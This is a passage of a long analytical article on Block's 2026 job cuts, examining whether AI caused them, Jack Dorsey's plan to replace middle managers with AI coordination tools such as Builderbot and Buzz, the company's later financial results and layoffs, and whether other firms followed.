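Dorsey and Ahuja appear to disagree about 2024. He wrote that the per-employee figure was flat at about $500,000 "from 2019 until 2024", while she gave $750,000 for 2024. They agree if he meant up to the start of 2024. If he meant to include that year, he was wrong, since even dividing by the average number of staff during 2024, instead of the number at the end, gives about $730,000.

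The forecast doubling in 2026 looks like powerful evidence, but most of it comes from the cut itself. Gross profit per employee can rise because gross profit grows or because the number of employees falls, and the two effects multiply:

12.20 ÷ 10.36 = 1.18 (growth in gross profit)

10,205 ÷ 6,000 = 1.70 (effect of having fewer employees)

1.18 × 1.70 = 2.0

Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, so each effect can be given a share of the rise. The natural logarithm of 1.70 is 0.53 and that of 1.18 is 0.16, for a total of 0.69. The smaller staff accounts for 0.53 of that total, or about three quarters of the rise. Without any cut, the same forecast would give about $1.20 million per employee.

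Any company can raise its gross profit per employee by dismissing people, with or without good AI tools. If Block had dismissed 4,200 employees at random, the figure would still have jumped the next day, because customers would have kept paying and borrowing through the same apps. The harm from losing the wrong people would appear later, in faults, missed opportunities and slower growth. The 2026 figure is a target that Block set by choosing its headcount, so it can't be evidence that AI made that headcount possible.

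The earlier years are more informative, since growth in gross profit accounts for more than half of the improvement between 2023 and 2025. But they don't clearly support the AI explanation either. The measure rose by about a third in 2024, when Block was enforcing its cap and goose was not yet in wide use. Much of the growth in late 2025 came from lending, which can expand quickly without many more employees.

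Ahuja's data show that Block was not becoming less efficient in 2025, which rebuts one version of the over-hiring charge. By this measure, Block was twice as efficient as before the pandemic. The data don't show why it improved, or whether it still had more people than it needed.

### Could all the explanations be true?

Fortune asked whether AI was "a catalyst or a cover" for the cut, but it could easily have been both. Over-hiring could have left Block with people it didn't need, better AI tools could have convinced its leaders they needed even fewer, and investors could have given them a reason to act at once.

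Information about which jobs Block cut would help to separate these causes, because each leads to different expectations:

| Main cause | Where the deepest cuts should be | What the timing should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Over-hiring | Duplicate teams, extra managers, abandoned projects | The 2024 reorganisation |
| Money | Expensive jobs that bring in little gross profit soon | Weak shares or a forecast at risk |
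| AI | Work that the tools were already doing | A clear improvement in the tools |

Block published no such breakdown, and what it did disclose fits more than one explanation. Ahuja told Estrada that Block would have no hard cap on its headcount and would keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering, which fits both the money and AI explanations. The timing is also ambiguous. The cut came about two months after the improvement Dorsey described, but it also followed a bad year for the shares and came on the day of the annual results.

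The best evidence would come from giving two similar teams the same workload and only one of them the AI tools, which Block could have done to measure how many people the tools replaced. It could still publish how many jobs each department lost and how much of that department's work AI was doing before the cuts. If AI was the main cause, the most jobs should have been lost in customer service and in engineering, where Ahuja reported 40% more code per engineer. Deep cuts in departments with little automation would suggest that Block was cutting surplus staff or dropping work.

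Even with perfect records, nobody could assign each cause an exact share of the cuts. Suppose 1,200 of Block's 10,200 employees were surplus, and AI could do a quarter of everyone's work. Removing the surplus first leaves 9,000 people, and AI then replaces 2,250 of them. If AI's effect is counted first, it replaces 2,550 people, and only 900 of the remaining 7,650 are surplus. Block ends with 6,750 people either way, but AI accounts for 300 more of the cuts in the second calculation. To reach 6,000, Block would also have to drop some projects or ask people to work harder.

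The cut had more than one cause. Without better AI tools, Block would probably have kept shrinking by about a tenth each year, as it had since 2023. If it hadn't over-hired earlier, its leaders would have had fewer people to spare, even with the same tools. And if investors had cared only about growth, Dorsey would have had a stronger reason to keep more staff and use the tools to build more.

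## What kind of company did Dorsey want to build?

Dorsey wanted Block to have almost no middle managers. AI would keep track of the company's work and give employees the information they needed, while the employees built products and made the difficult decisions. By the autumn of 2026, Block had built tools that did some of this, mainly for its engineers, but it had not shown that a company of 6,000 people could do without managers.

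### Four things to build

In the shareholder letter, Dorsey limited Block to building four things. His names for them are abstract, but the ideas are fairly simple:

| Dorsey's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer capabilities | Basic financial services that Block can combine in different ways | Taking a card payment or making a loan |
| Interfaces | The apps and devices through which customers use those services | A Square till or the Cash App app |
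| Proactive intelligence | AI that offers help before the customer asks | A warning in Cash App that a bill is due before payday |
| An intelligence model to run operations | AI with an up-to-date picture of Block's own work | An employee asks which projects are stuck, and why |

Dorsey explained how the parts would work together in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha of Sequoia in spring 2026. They describe a restaurant that is about to run short of cash, as it does at the same time every year. Block's AI recognises the pattern from the restaurant's sales, puts together a short-term loan with suitable repayments, and offers it through Square before the owner starts looking for one. No product manager has designed that offer. If the AI can't meet a customer's need because Block lacks the necessary service, Block has found something to build next.

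Dorsey also wanted customers to shape products directly. He told Sequoia Capital that a shopkeeper whose inventory program lacks a feature should be able to ask Block's AI to build it immediately.

Block already had early versions of the third item. The owner of six shops called Comfortably Chic used Square AI, an assistant for sellers, to find out which days loyal customers came in, and planned marketing around those days. Block later added Managerbot, which warns sellers about problems such as rising food costs, and Moneybot, which does a similar job for Cash App customers. Block reported in May that about 70% of conversations with the two bots began with a prompt from the bot. Cash App customers who had acted on one of Moneybot's recommendations were five times as likely to use it again.

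Block concluded that customers value AI that helps them act. But customers who follow a bot's advice may have liked the bot more to begin with. To measure the effect of the advice, Block would have to offer it to a random half of its customers and compare how often the two halves returned.

The restaurant example also involves a conflict of interest. Block calls these tools "protectors", but it earns money when a customer borrows. It would have a reason to suggest the loan even if an owner who is short of cash might do better to delay a purchase.

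### Why have managers at all?

The model for running Block's own operations would replace managers. Dorsey and Botha begin their case for it with the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups made up a century, and about 5,000 men made up a legion. They argue that one person can manage only three to eight others, so any large organisation needs layers of leaders to carry reports up and orders down. American railways adopted the same structure in the 1850s, after informal management had led to fatal collisions, and other companies copied them.

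Information takes longer to travel through more layers of management. Dorsey and Botha think companies put up with this because they had no other way to coordinate thousands of people. They argue that AI can now do this coordination. Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record, such as a message, document, code change or recorded meeting. An AI system can read these records and maintain what the essay calls a "company world model", a constantly updated account of what people are building and where they are stuck. Employees can then consult the model instead of waiting for a manager to pass information along, and the company has "no need for a permanent middle management layer". Munis (2026), covering the essay for Fortune, called this the "complete extinction" of middle management.

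Dorsey and Botha are persuasive about delay. A decision that has to pass through four busy people can easily take a week, and a good search tool would often make the wait unnecessary.

They are less convincing about the quality of the information. They call money "the most honest signal in the world", because a purchase is a fact, while survey answers may be lies. That applies to Block's customers, but the model of the company itself would rest mostly on what employees write, and an engineer can write that a project is going well when it isn't. Employees may also become more guarded if they know that an AI system reads everything, and a manager sometimes learns about a problem only because someone mentions it in private.

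Dorsey and Botha also say a company needs a rich supply of customer data to make its model useful, which would limit how many others could follow Block. Dorsey told Sequoia Capital that businesses without a deepening understanding of their customers would struggle to survive. By August he was promoting the approach more widely, and Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reported that Dorsey thought other businesses could replicate it.

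### How flat is flat?

On the same podcast, Dorsey said that the longest chain between him and any employee was "probably five" levels. He wanted to cut it to two or three during 2026. Ideally, he said, all 6,000 people would report to him, though he conceded this sounded "somewhat ridiculous" by the standards of the old structure.

Removing two or three levels is a bigger change than it sounds. If every manager leads s people and there are n levels below Dorsey, the company has room for this many employees:

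s + s² + … + sⁿ

For a company of 6,000, that gives:

| Levels below Dorsey | People per manager | Managers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 or 6 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 8 or 9 | about 700 |
| 3 | 18 | about 340 |
| 2 | 77 | 77 |
| 1 | 6,000 | none |

Going from five levels to three would triple the size of each manager's team and remove more than two thirds of the managers. With two levels, each manager would lead almost ten times as many people as the maximum in Dorsey and Botha's essay. Real companies are less regular than this calculation assumes, and many people at Block were probably already fewer than five levels from Dorsey. Even so, AI would have to take over much of the managers' work at three levels, and at two the remaining managers could hardly know their own staff.

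### Who would do the managers' work?

Dorsey and Botha divide the remaining employees into three roles:

- **Individual contributors** build and run things. They include engineers, designers and salespeople, and would be the largest group.
- **Directly responsible individuals**, or DRIs, each own a problem. One might spend 90 days trying to stop a certain type of shop from leaving Square, with authority to call on engineers and lending specialists from anywhere in the company.
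- **Player-coaches** help others improve while doing the same kind of work themselves. A player-coach in engineering still writes code.

In a conventional company, one manager often sets a team's priorities, keeps it informed, trains its members and judges their work. Under the new plan, DRIs set priorities, AI keeps people informed, and player-coaches do the training. Dorsey said individual contributors still reported to player-coaches in spring 2026, but he expected coaching to become an assignment that gave the coach no authority over them. Fortune reported that the crypto exchange Coinbase also replaced managers with "player-coaches" in May.

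Separating the roles lets a good teacher teach without also having to be a strategist. Many companies instead promote their best engineers into management, where they stop doing the work they are good at and may be poor at leading people.

It also leaves no one responsible for some decisions. Two DRIs may both have full authority to ask for the same engineer in the same week, and Dorsey and Botha don't explain who would decide between them. They also don't say who would set pay or dismiss people, which a coach with no authority would struggle to do. If nobody in the middle of the company can settle such questions, they will go to the top.

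### What is "a mini AGI"?

Dorsey summed up this idea in the essay, on the podcast and in an interview with WIRED by saying that a company could be "a mini AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Dorsey meant that any company is already a kind of intelligence because it gathers information and acts on it, not that Block had built an AGI. But he thought companies waste much of what their people know as it passes from one person to the next. With AI at the centre, he said, anyone could "have a conversation with the company".

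Dorsey gave the board as an example. Directors usually see prepared slides every quarter and have limited time for questions. If they could question the model whenever they liked, they could spend the meeting on larger decisions. He imagined financial analysts questioning the model too, within the American rule that stops companies from giving important information to some investors before others.

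A director could learn more this way than from slides that managers have chosen, but would also need to know when the model was wrong. If a manager gives the board a false figure, the board can ask how it happened, and the manager may lose their job.

When the podcast's host, Brian Halligan, suggested that AI would make most of the decisions under "Dorsey mode", both guests disagreed. Botha said that a core group of managers would set the goals and that other employees would correct the system as they worked. Dorsey said AI would give people more context for their decisions, and that ideally customers would make most of them through their requests. He admitted that getting these models to predict what would happen next was still "very much a research bet".

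### What did Block build?

Block announced Builderbot, its coding system, on 17 June 2026, though its engineers had been using it for months. An employee describes a bug or a new feature in a Slack message, and Builderbot coordinates several AI agents that find the relevant code, write the change, submit it for review, and revise it if a test fails or a colleague objects. According to Block (2026), Builderbot performed 200,000 operations a day and completed about 1,500 changes a week, or 15% of all changes to production code. Block had given the same daily count and percentage for early April, so either Builderbot's share of the work had stopped growing or Block was reusing its spring figures.

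Builderbot mostly does engineering work, but it also removes some coordination. A Cash App engineer who needs a change in an unfamiliar Square service would normally have to find the team that runs it, explain the problem and wait. Builderbot can work on any code in the company, so the engineer can start right away. The change still affects the Square team, so someone has to make sure that the team knows about it and can refuse it.

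Buzz, a workplace chat program in which AI agents are members, is closer to what Dorsey and Botha described. Block released it as free, open-source software on 21 July. As Block explains in *Introducing Buzz* (2026), each agent has its own identity and permissions, and can post messages, review code and run approved tasks alongside people. Dorsey said Block built Buzz to depend less on Slack and GitHub, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026).

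Block's engineers gave a more revealing reason in *Buzz!*, a post on the company's engineering blog: "Agents made individual work faster and teamwork slower." Each person had been working alone with an agent, copying its answers into Slack and colleagues' replies back to it. Whenever work passed from one person to another, someone had to explain everything again. This supports Dorsey's view that giving everyone an AI assistant isn't enough. It also means AI had been creating coordination work at Block while he was planning to replace coordinators with it.

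In Buzz, a team can open a channel for a single bug and keep the discussion, code, tests and final decision there. Someone who runs into the same bug six months later can find out why the team rejected the obvious fix. The engineers often have one capable agent direct a group of cheaper ones, and they reported that agents had begun to recruit each other and divide up work without being told to.

Dorsey told analysts in August that Buzz was probably the best example of Block's growing "context and memory for the entire company", according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Asked for evidence that the reorganisation was on track, he pointed to how fast Block was releasing products and noted that a very small team had built Buzz. That is good evidence that a few skilled engineers with AI agents can produce a lot of software, but weaker evidence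 about management, since small teams building something new have always needed few managers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at Buzz's launch that Block had not finished the feature that makes an automated task wait for approval, and had published no figures on Buzz's use outside the company.

By October, Ahuja expected agents to appear on organisation charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, quoted her as saying she had heard of "a couple companies" already doing this. Her forecast was about companies in general, and she didn't say that Block's own chart included agents. She added that agents, like people, "need to be developed over time", with more context and a clear understanding of their goals.

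If she is right, companies may end up doing more management with fewer managers. An engineer with ten agents has to give each one a task and the information it needs, then check its output. This is a manager's work, and it takes time the engineer could have spent on other things.

### What else do managers do?

Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that other companies have tried to work without a hierarchy. They write that Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, that many people left Zappos after it abolished managers' titles, and that the games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. In their view, all three lacked a technology that could carry information as well as a hierarchy does.

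Halligan had tried something similar at HubSpot, the software company he co-founded. He abolished titles and organisation charts about four years after it started, and "everyone lost their mind". He gave up after about nine months. He told Dorsey that HubSpot had lacked an intelligent system to help with decisions, and the essay gives the same explanation. But his staff disliked the idea itself, and better information might not have changed that. People use titles to see whether their careers are progressing and to show other employers what they have done.

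Google removed its engineering managers in 2002 but brought them back within months because engineers were taking expense claims and personal disputes straight to co-founder Larry Page. Software could now handle the expense claims, but it would have more trouble resolving disputes between colleagues.

Good managers also make their staff better at their jobs. In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton studied the supervisors of technology-based service workers at a large company. Replacing a boss from the worst 10% with one from the best 10% raised a team's output by more than adding one worker to a team of nine. This finding partly fits Dorsey's plan, because player-coaches would still help people improve, but they would have little time to do it. A player-coach who leads 18 people and spends half of a 40-hour week on their own work has a little over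 an hour a week for each person. With 77 people, it would be about 16 minutes.

Removing layers doesn't necessarily give employees more freedom either. *The Flattened Firm* (2012), Julie Wulf's study of large American companies, found that flattening could leave more decisions with the people at the top. Dorsey may partly want this. He told Sequoia Capital that his most consistent mistake at Block had been "delegating way too much", when he let Square and Cash App have their own chief executives. A system that lets him see everyone's work would make it easier for him to intervene anywhere in the company, even if it also lets employees act without asking.

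### Who answers for a mistake?

Block can't experiment as freely as a games company because it lends money, holds people's wages, and offers some of its banking services through a bank it owns, Square Financial Services. In January 2025, regulators in 48 US states fined it $80 million over weak controls against money laundering at Cash App.

Dorsey and Botha would leave ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and the most dangerous choices to people. But someone has to recognise such a case before it reaches a person. In their restaurant example, AI puts together a loan that no product manager designed. Thousands of these loans together could treat one group of borrowers unfairly, even if each one seems too small and routine to be a high-stakes decision.

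The DRIs are supposed to be responsible for the results, but a DRI might move to another problem after 90 days, and a lender may not discover for months that it has been lending to the wrong people. Under the old structure, the head of lending would probably still be there when the losses appeared. Block could solve this by making some DRIs permanent, which the essay allows, but a permanent owner of lending with authority over other people's work would look a lot like a manager.

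Block has dealt with part of the problem in its tool Buzz, where an agent signs its work with its own digital key and the record shows which person authorised it and under what conditions. Before that, agents often used an employee's account, so colleagues couldn't always tell who had done what. When Block's engineers held a quick poll on whose account a shared agent should use, "everyone volunteered someone else". Signatures make mistakes traceable, but they can't show whether the person who authorised the agent understood the task or checked the result.

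Block also limited Builderbot to working on code and system settings, with no access to customers' data. Builderbot makes changes nearly autonomously, but a person makes the final decision to release them into the live service. Block reported that the frequency of faults following a code change fell by over 70% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and credited both AI and a wider effort to improve reliability. The new structure can't explain much of that improvement, since Block announced it only five weeks before the quarter ended.

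Dorsey and Botha wrote that parts of the plan would "likely break before they work", and asked readers to test their ideas. They also wrote that Block was far enough along to show the idea was "more than theory". At that point Block still had managers, and Dorsey counted up to five levels of staff below him.

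## What happened at Block after the cut?

Block did better in 2026 than it had forecast to investors in February. By the end of September, with roughly 6,000 employees, it had earned nearly four fifths of its full-year profit forecast. But most of the growth came from lending, which was already rising fast before the cut. On 4 November, the company told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs.

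### Did Block meet its February forecast?

The first-half figures come from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Block's November shareholder letter.

| Millions of dollars | Gross profit | Change from 2025 | Adjusted operating income | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
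| January–March 2026 | 2,909 | +27% | 728 | +56% |
| April–June | 3,166 | +25% | 864 | +57% |
| July–September | 3,240 | +22% | 923 | +92% |
| First nine months | 9,315 | +24% | 2,515 | +68% |
| February forecast for all of 2026 | 12,200 | +18% | 3,200 | +54% |

To reach its February forecast for adjusted operating income, Block needed $685 million in the last three months of the year, less than it had earned in any of the previous three quarters. Block raised its forecasts each time it reported results. It raised its gross profit forecast from $12.20 billion to $12.33 billion in May, $12.51 billion in August and $12.63 billion in November. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported the November increase for Reuters in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*.

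The cut caused no obvious jump or collapse in gross profit growth. Gross profit was already growing 24% a year in the last quarter of 2025, and nearly two thirds of the first quarter of 2026 had passed when Dorsey announced the cut. Growth then slowed a little each quarter. Block's forecast of $3.32 billion in gross profit for the fourth quarter implies growth of about 15%, though it had beaten its forecasts for the second and third quarters by more than $100 million each. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because growth was now measured against the months in late 2025 when Block's lending took off.

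These results show that Block could run its services and keep growing for at least seven months with about 6,000 people, which was uncertain in February. Many companies would struggle to do that after losing two fifths of their staff in a day. The results can't show that AI made it possible, because there is no identical company that made the same cut without the tools to compare Block with.

### Where did the extra profit come from?

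Block's total costs went up after the cut. It spent $4.51 billion on running the company in the first half of 2026, up from $3.84 billion a year earlier, excluding restructuring, legal and a few other charges. Adjusted profit rose because gross profit grew by $1.25 billion, more than costs did. About two thirds of that growth came from Financial Solutions, Block's name for its lending and banking services.

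The savings from the cut were real, but higher spending elsewhere hid them. Block estimates that the February restructuring will save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's summary of Business Insider's reporting. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about $200,000 a year for each lost job. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $443 million higher than a year earlier, so the savings could account for about half of the improvement.

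Shaju and Srivastava reported that losses on loans and payments rose 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million, an increase of about $238 million. That increase, from unpaid loans, fraud and failed payments, was slightly more than Block saved on salaries that quarter. Such losses are a normal cost of a growing loan business, and Block earned more from the loans than it lost. But an investor who looked only at the profit figure could attribute gains from lending to the job cuts.

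Block's spending on product development fell 16% in the second quarter, which the company attributed to lower personnel costs after the February cut. In the third quarter it fell 11%, to $636 million, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The report interprets lower development costs alongside higher gross profit as a sign that AI and automation were filling the gap left by the missing staff.

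That conclusion goes too far, because a company that had employed too many engineers or dropped some of its projects would show the same combination. Gross profit in 2026 also came mainly from products that Block had built in earlier years, so weaker engineering would take time to reduce it.

Development spending fell by a much smaller percentage than staff, which Block cut by 41%. Block may have dismissed a smaller share of its engineers than of other employees, or it may have kept the more expensive ones. Part of the explanation is that an employer that replaces an engineer's work with AI agents has to pay for the computing. In its letter for the first quarter, Block said that higher software and cloud costs had offset some of the savings on personnel.

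### What did the cut cost?

The cut cost $495 million, near the top of the range Block had estimated in February, or about $118,000 for each job. Block finished the restructuring in the second quarter, as planned, and added nothing to the total over the summer. If Block saves as much as it expects, it will recover the money in about seven months.

Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the reduction in headcount at over 40%. Block had 10,205 employees at the end of 2025, so that leaves fewer than about 6,120, which fits Dorsey's target of just under 6,000. American companies usually publish an exact count in their annual reports, and Block's next one is due in early 2027. The total includes some new hires, because Block expanded its field sales team in the United States and abroad in the first quarter while it was cutting other jobs.

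Ordinary operating income, which includes the cost of the cut, looks much worse than the adjusted measure:

| First half of the year, millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | 1,016 | 1,592 |
| Operating income | 813 | 275 |

The job cuts explain less than half of the gap between the two measures in 2026. Block also set aside large sums for legal cases, including in the third quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports $435 million of restructuring, legal and other charges for that quarter and attributes most of it to the legal cases. Such charges came to about $1.66 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the cost of the cut.

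### Did Block dismiss the wrong people?

In some cases it did, as Dorsey admitted on Sequoia Capital's podcast that spring. He didn't say how many or what kinds of jobs were involved.

Even a full count of returning employees would understate how many people Block dismissed by mistake. A company that finds it has dismissed someone it needed can ask the person back, hire someone new, or spread the work among the remaining staff, and only rehiring clearly reveals the mistake. Some of the people Block most wanted back would already have found other jobs, and others might refuse to return to a company that had just dismissed them.

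On their own, mistakes of this kind are also weak evidence about AI, because a plan made in under three weeks would probably have included errors even if the tools could do everything Dorsey believed they could. Better evidence would be cases in which Block dismissed someone because it expected an AI tool to do the work, and the tool then couldn't do it.

### Did the service get worse?

Block's main evidence on reliability is the falling rate of faults after code changes. In May it reported that the rate was over 40% lower in the first quarter than in the last quarter of 2025, and that it had continued to fall in the two months after the cut. That is encouraging, since a company that had lost too many experienced engineers might expect more faults.

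But this is a rate per change, and Block's engineers were making far more changes than before. A team that makes 1,000 changes and causes ten faults has a rate of 1%. If AI agents split the same work into 2,500 smaller changes and the team still causes ten faults, the rate falls to 0.4%. The company can report a 60% improvement even though its customers have as many problems as before. Smaller changes are often safer, so some of Block's improvement may well be real. The number and length of outages would better measure what customers experienced.

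Loan losses are an independent check on quality. Many of Block's consumer loans last only about six weeks, so bad lending decisions show up quickly. In the third quarter, losses grew by about 66% while consumer lending grew by 40%. That gap is a possible warning sign, though it was wider in the first quarter, when losses rose 195% and lending rose 82%, and Block had its full staff for most of that quarter.

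New customers probably explain much of the difference. Block loses 3.16% on Cash App Borrow loans to people in their first six months with the product, and 2.67% on loans to people who have used it for over a year. Its losses therefore rise when it lends to many new customers at once, even if its risk models work as well as before. Ahuja told Reuters in November that repayment rates on these loans remained strong. These figures give no sign that the cut damaged Block's lending, although a recession would be a harder test.

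### Did Block release more products?

Adams reported in August that Dorsey credited AI with faster product releases. The list for the spring is long. It includes:

- a $40-a-month mobile phone plan
- Cash App accounts for children aged 6 to 12, which a parent controls
- stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of the dollar
- savings accounts for businesses that use Square
- Cash App Tags, small chips that let customers pay by tapping an everyday object

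The Tags sold out within hours each time Block released a batch. But these products reached customers within weeks or months of the cut, so the larger staff must have done much of the work on at least some of them. In February, for example, Block began testing a version of Afterpay that lets people choose instalments before they pay. The products it releases in 2027 will be better evidence of what the smaller company can do.

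Neighborhoods, a loyalty scheme that lets Cash App customers follow and earn rewards from nearby Square sellers, grew especially fast. In *How Block added 30,000 merchants to its new network*, Pizzolato (2026) traced the scheme to a plan Dorsey first outlined in 2024. Dorsey called Neighborhoods a key driver of Cash App's growth to 60 million active accounts in September.

The number of sellers in Neighborhoods grew more than tenfold after Block started to enrol them automatically. Automatic enrolment needs few employees with or without AI, though it may have been a clever decision. The scheme was also still small. In June, its sellers were taking payments at a rate of $1 billion a year, about a third of 1% of all payments through Square.

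In the autumn Block launched Builderlab, a service centred on Buzz that sells other companies the AI software Block had developed for its own staff. Owen Jennings expected the fourth quarter to be the first in which Block earned revenue directly from AI tools. Unlike Block's employees, outside customers can give up the tools if they don't save enough work, so their renewals may soon provide better evidence of the tools' value than any count of use inside Block.

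### What about compliance?

Block agreed to pay $764 million to end a Justice Department investigation into its anti-money-laundering controls, according to AiSeek's *Block agrees to $764 million settlement in DOJ money-laundering investigation* (2026). AiSeek also reports a separate $45 million settlement with 46 states, which had accused Block of misleading people about Cash App's safety. On 17 November, Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to shareholders who had sued it for securities fraud, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026). Neither the Justice Department deal nor the shareholder deal was final when these reports appeared.

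The three settlements total about $1.25 billion, roughly what Block expects the February cut to save over a year and a half. The cut is not to blame for them, since the shareholders bought their shares between February 2020 and August 2024, before it happened, and a federal investigation of this size usually takes years. If anything, the cases suggest that a larger staff had not kept Block out of trouble.

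They do show that weak controls can be expensive, and that a company may not pay for them until years later. If the smaller company is now missing suspicious payments, regulators might not find out until the end of the decade. Block seems to have understood this risk in February, when it kept nearly all of its compliance team.

### What became of the people who left?

Severance gave most dismissed American employees some time to look for work. Someone with less than a year at Block received 20 weeks' pay, which lasted until mid-July, and health care until late August. Anyone still looking in November would have had neither for more than two months, unless they had received more pay for long service.

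Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026) describes the job search of Sneh Hira, who was laid off in the February cut. She compared it to dating, with promising interviews followed by silence or rejection. Her experience doesn't show how the more than 4,000 others who lost their jobs fared.

Individual stories about how the dismissed staff fared can mislead in either direction. Journalists have more reason to write about a long, frustrating job search than about someone who started a new job in April, but people who find work quickly are more likely to announce it online. The staff also ranged from engineers with experience of AI agents to customer service workers, and their prospects probably differed greatly. A fair assessment would require following all of them, or a random sample, and comparing their new pay with what they earned at Block.

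### Why did Block cut jobs again in November?

On 3 November, Block reported its highest quarterly adjusted profit of the year. The next day, it told employees in Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations that it was eliminating some of their roles. The cuts affected both Cash App and Square, according to Baller Alert's summary. As in February, some people were to leave with severance and others entered consultation. Block didn't disclose the number of cuts and declined to comment.

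In the internal message, managers explained rather vaguely that they were "reducing the number of roles, changing some responsibilities, and shifting some reporting lines". They also mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could concentrate on more complex work. They didn't name AI, but it was presumably what they meant by "better tools".

AI is a more plausible reason for these cuts than for many of the February ones. Block had already automated most of Cash App's customer service enquiries and planned to do the same at Square. The fall in customer service jobs several months later could mean that the plan worked, or that Block simply wanted to spend less on customer service. Only data on how well customers' problems were solved could show which.

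Cuts in Risk Operations are more surprising. Teams with this name usually review suspicious payments and accounts. That work is closely related to compliance, which Block had protected in February, and Block was about to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over its controls against money laundering.

The November layoffs weaken Dorsey's argument for a single cut. Block had completed the February restructuring by the end of June, so they can't have been a delayed part of it. They were at least the fifth round since January 2024.

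The argument for a single cut was always in some tension with Dorsey's claim that the tools were getting better every week. If they keep improving, the number of people Block needs may keep falling. Suppose that next year the tools let each employee do 20% more, while the amount of work grows by 15%. A company that needed 6,000 people would then need only 5,750. One cut could not permanently match the number of employees to the work, though the company could avoid another round of layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled or finding more for people to do.

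Investors' expectations also put pressure on Block to limit spending on salaries. In November, Block forecast that in 2027 gross profit would grow by 15%, to $14.52 billion, and adjusted operating income would grow by 30%. If 2026 turns out as Block expected in August, it can meet both targets only if its costs rise by no more than about 9%. Lending losses and marketing costs have been growing faster than that, which leaves less money for salaries.

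Dorsey could still be right that one large cut does less harm than several. If the November round affected 100 people, most employees will have had a much calmer year than with four rounds of 1,000. If it affected 1,000, that would be about a sixth of the remaining staff, and the February cut would look like the first of a series. Either way, employees now know they can be laid off even after surviving the big cut and even when the company is making record profits.

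## Have most companies followed Block?

By early December 2026, most companies had not followed Block. Employers, including some outside the technology industry, blamed AI for far more job cuts than in 2025. But few cut as deeply as Block, and most firms in the available surveys said AI had not affected their staffing. Dorsey's forecast had almost twelve weeks left, but it could come true only if interpreted loosely.

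### What exactly did Dorsey predict?

Angelo (2026) reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* that Dorsey told shareholders that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes". That year ends on 26 February 2027. For the forecast to come true, most companies must both come to share his view of AI and act on it. A company that cuts jobs only to please investors meets only the second condition.

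Dorsey didn't say which companies he meant. He can't sensibly have meant all of them, since most are too small to have layers of management to remove. A fairer test is whether a majority (at least 251) of the companies in the S&P 500, which includes Block, have followed it.

"Similar structural changes" could mean several things:

| Reading | What a company would have to do by 26 February 2027 |
|---|---|
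| Strict | Cut about 40% of its staff and give AI as a main reason |
| Moderate | Cut at least 10% of its staff, or remove a layer of managers, because of AI |
| Loose | Reorganise some of its work around AI, with or without job cuts |

The moderate reading is probably closest to what investors understood. Dorsey wrote about structure as well as headcount, so a company could follow him without matching the size of his cut. Under the loose reading, he predicted very little, because a company that reorganised its customer service around a chatbot would count.

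By spring 2027, most large American companies will have published their latest staff numbers in their annual reports. Readers will then be able to check which companies shrank, but they won't be able to tell why from those numbers.

### How many job cuts do employers attribute to AI?

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It counts the job cuts that employers in the United States announce each month and records the reasons they give. Its totals appear in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and its AI figures in two articles from a trade publication, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Together they give this:

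| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers cited AI for 2.6 times as many cuts as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose even faster because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Total announced cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, partly because government cuts had been unusually high the year before.

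These numbers are much too small for the strict reading to be true. If 251 companies had each cut as many jobs as Block, the total would be about 1.05 million. That is more than seven times the number of cuts employers attributed to AI, and well above the number they announced for all reasons. The moderate reading is harder to rule out because these totals don't show how many companies made the cuts.

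The monthly count also hasn't risen steadily. Employers hardly mentioned AI from August to October, and one company may account for much of the jump in November. Procter & Gamble (P&G), a household goods company based in Ohio, announced a plan that month to shrink its manufacturing and distribution workforce. Announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Neither article says how many of these Challenger assigned to P&G, but if most were P&G's, a single plan that runs until 2030 produced much of the month's AI total.

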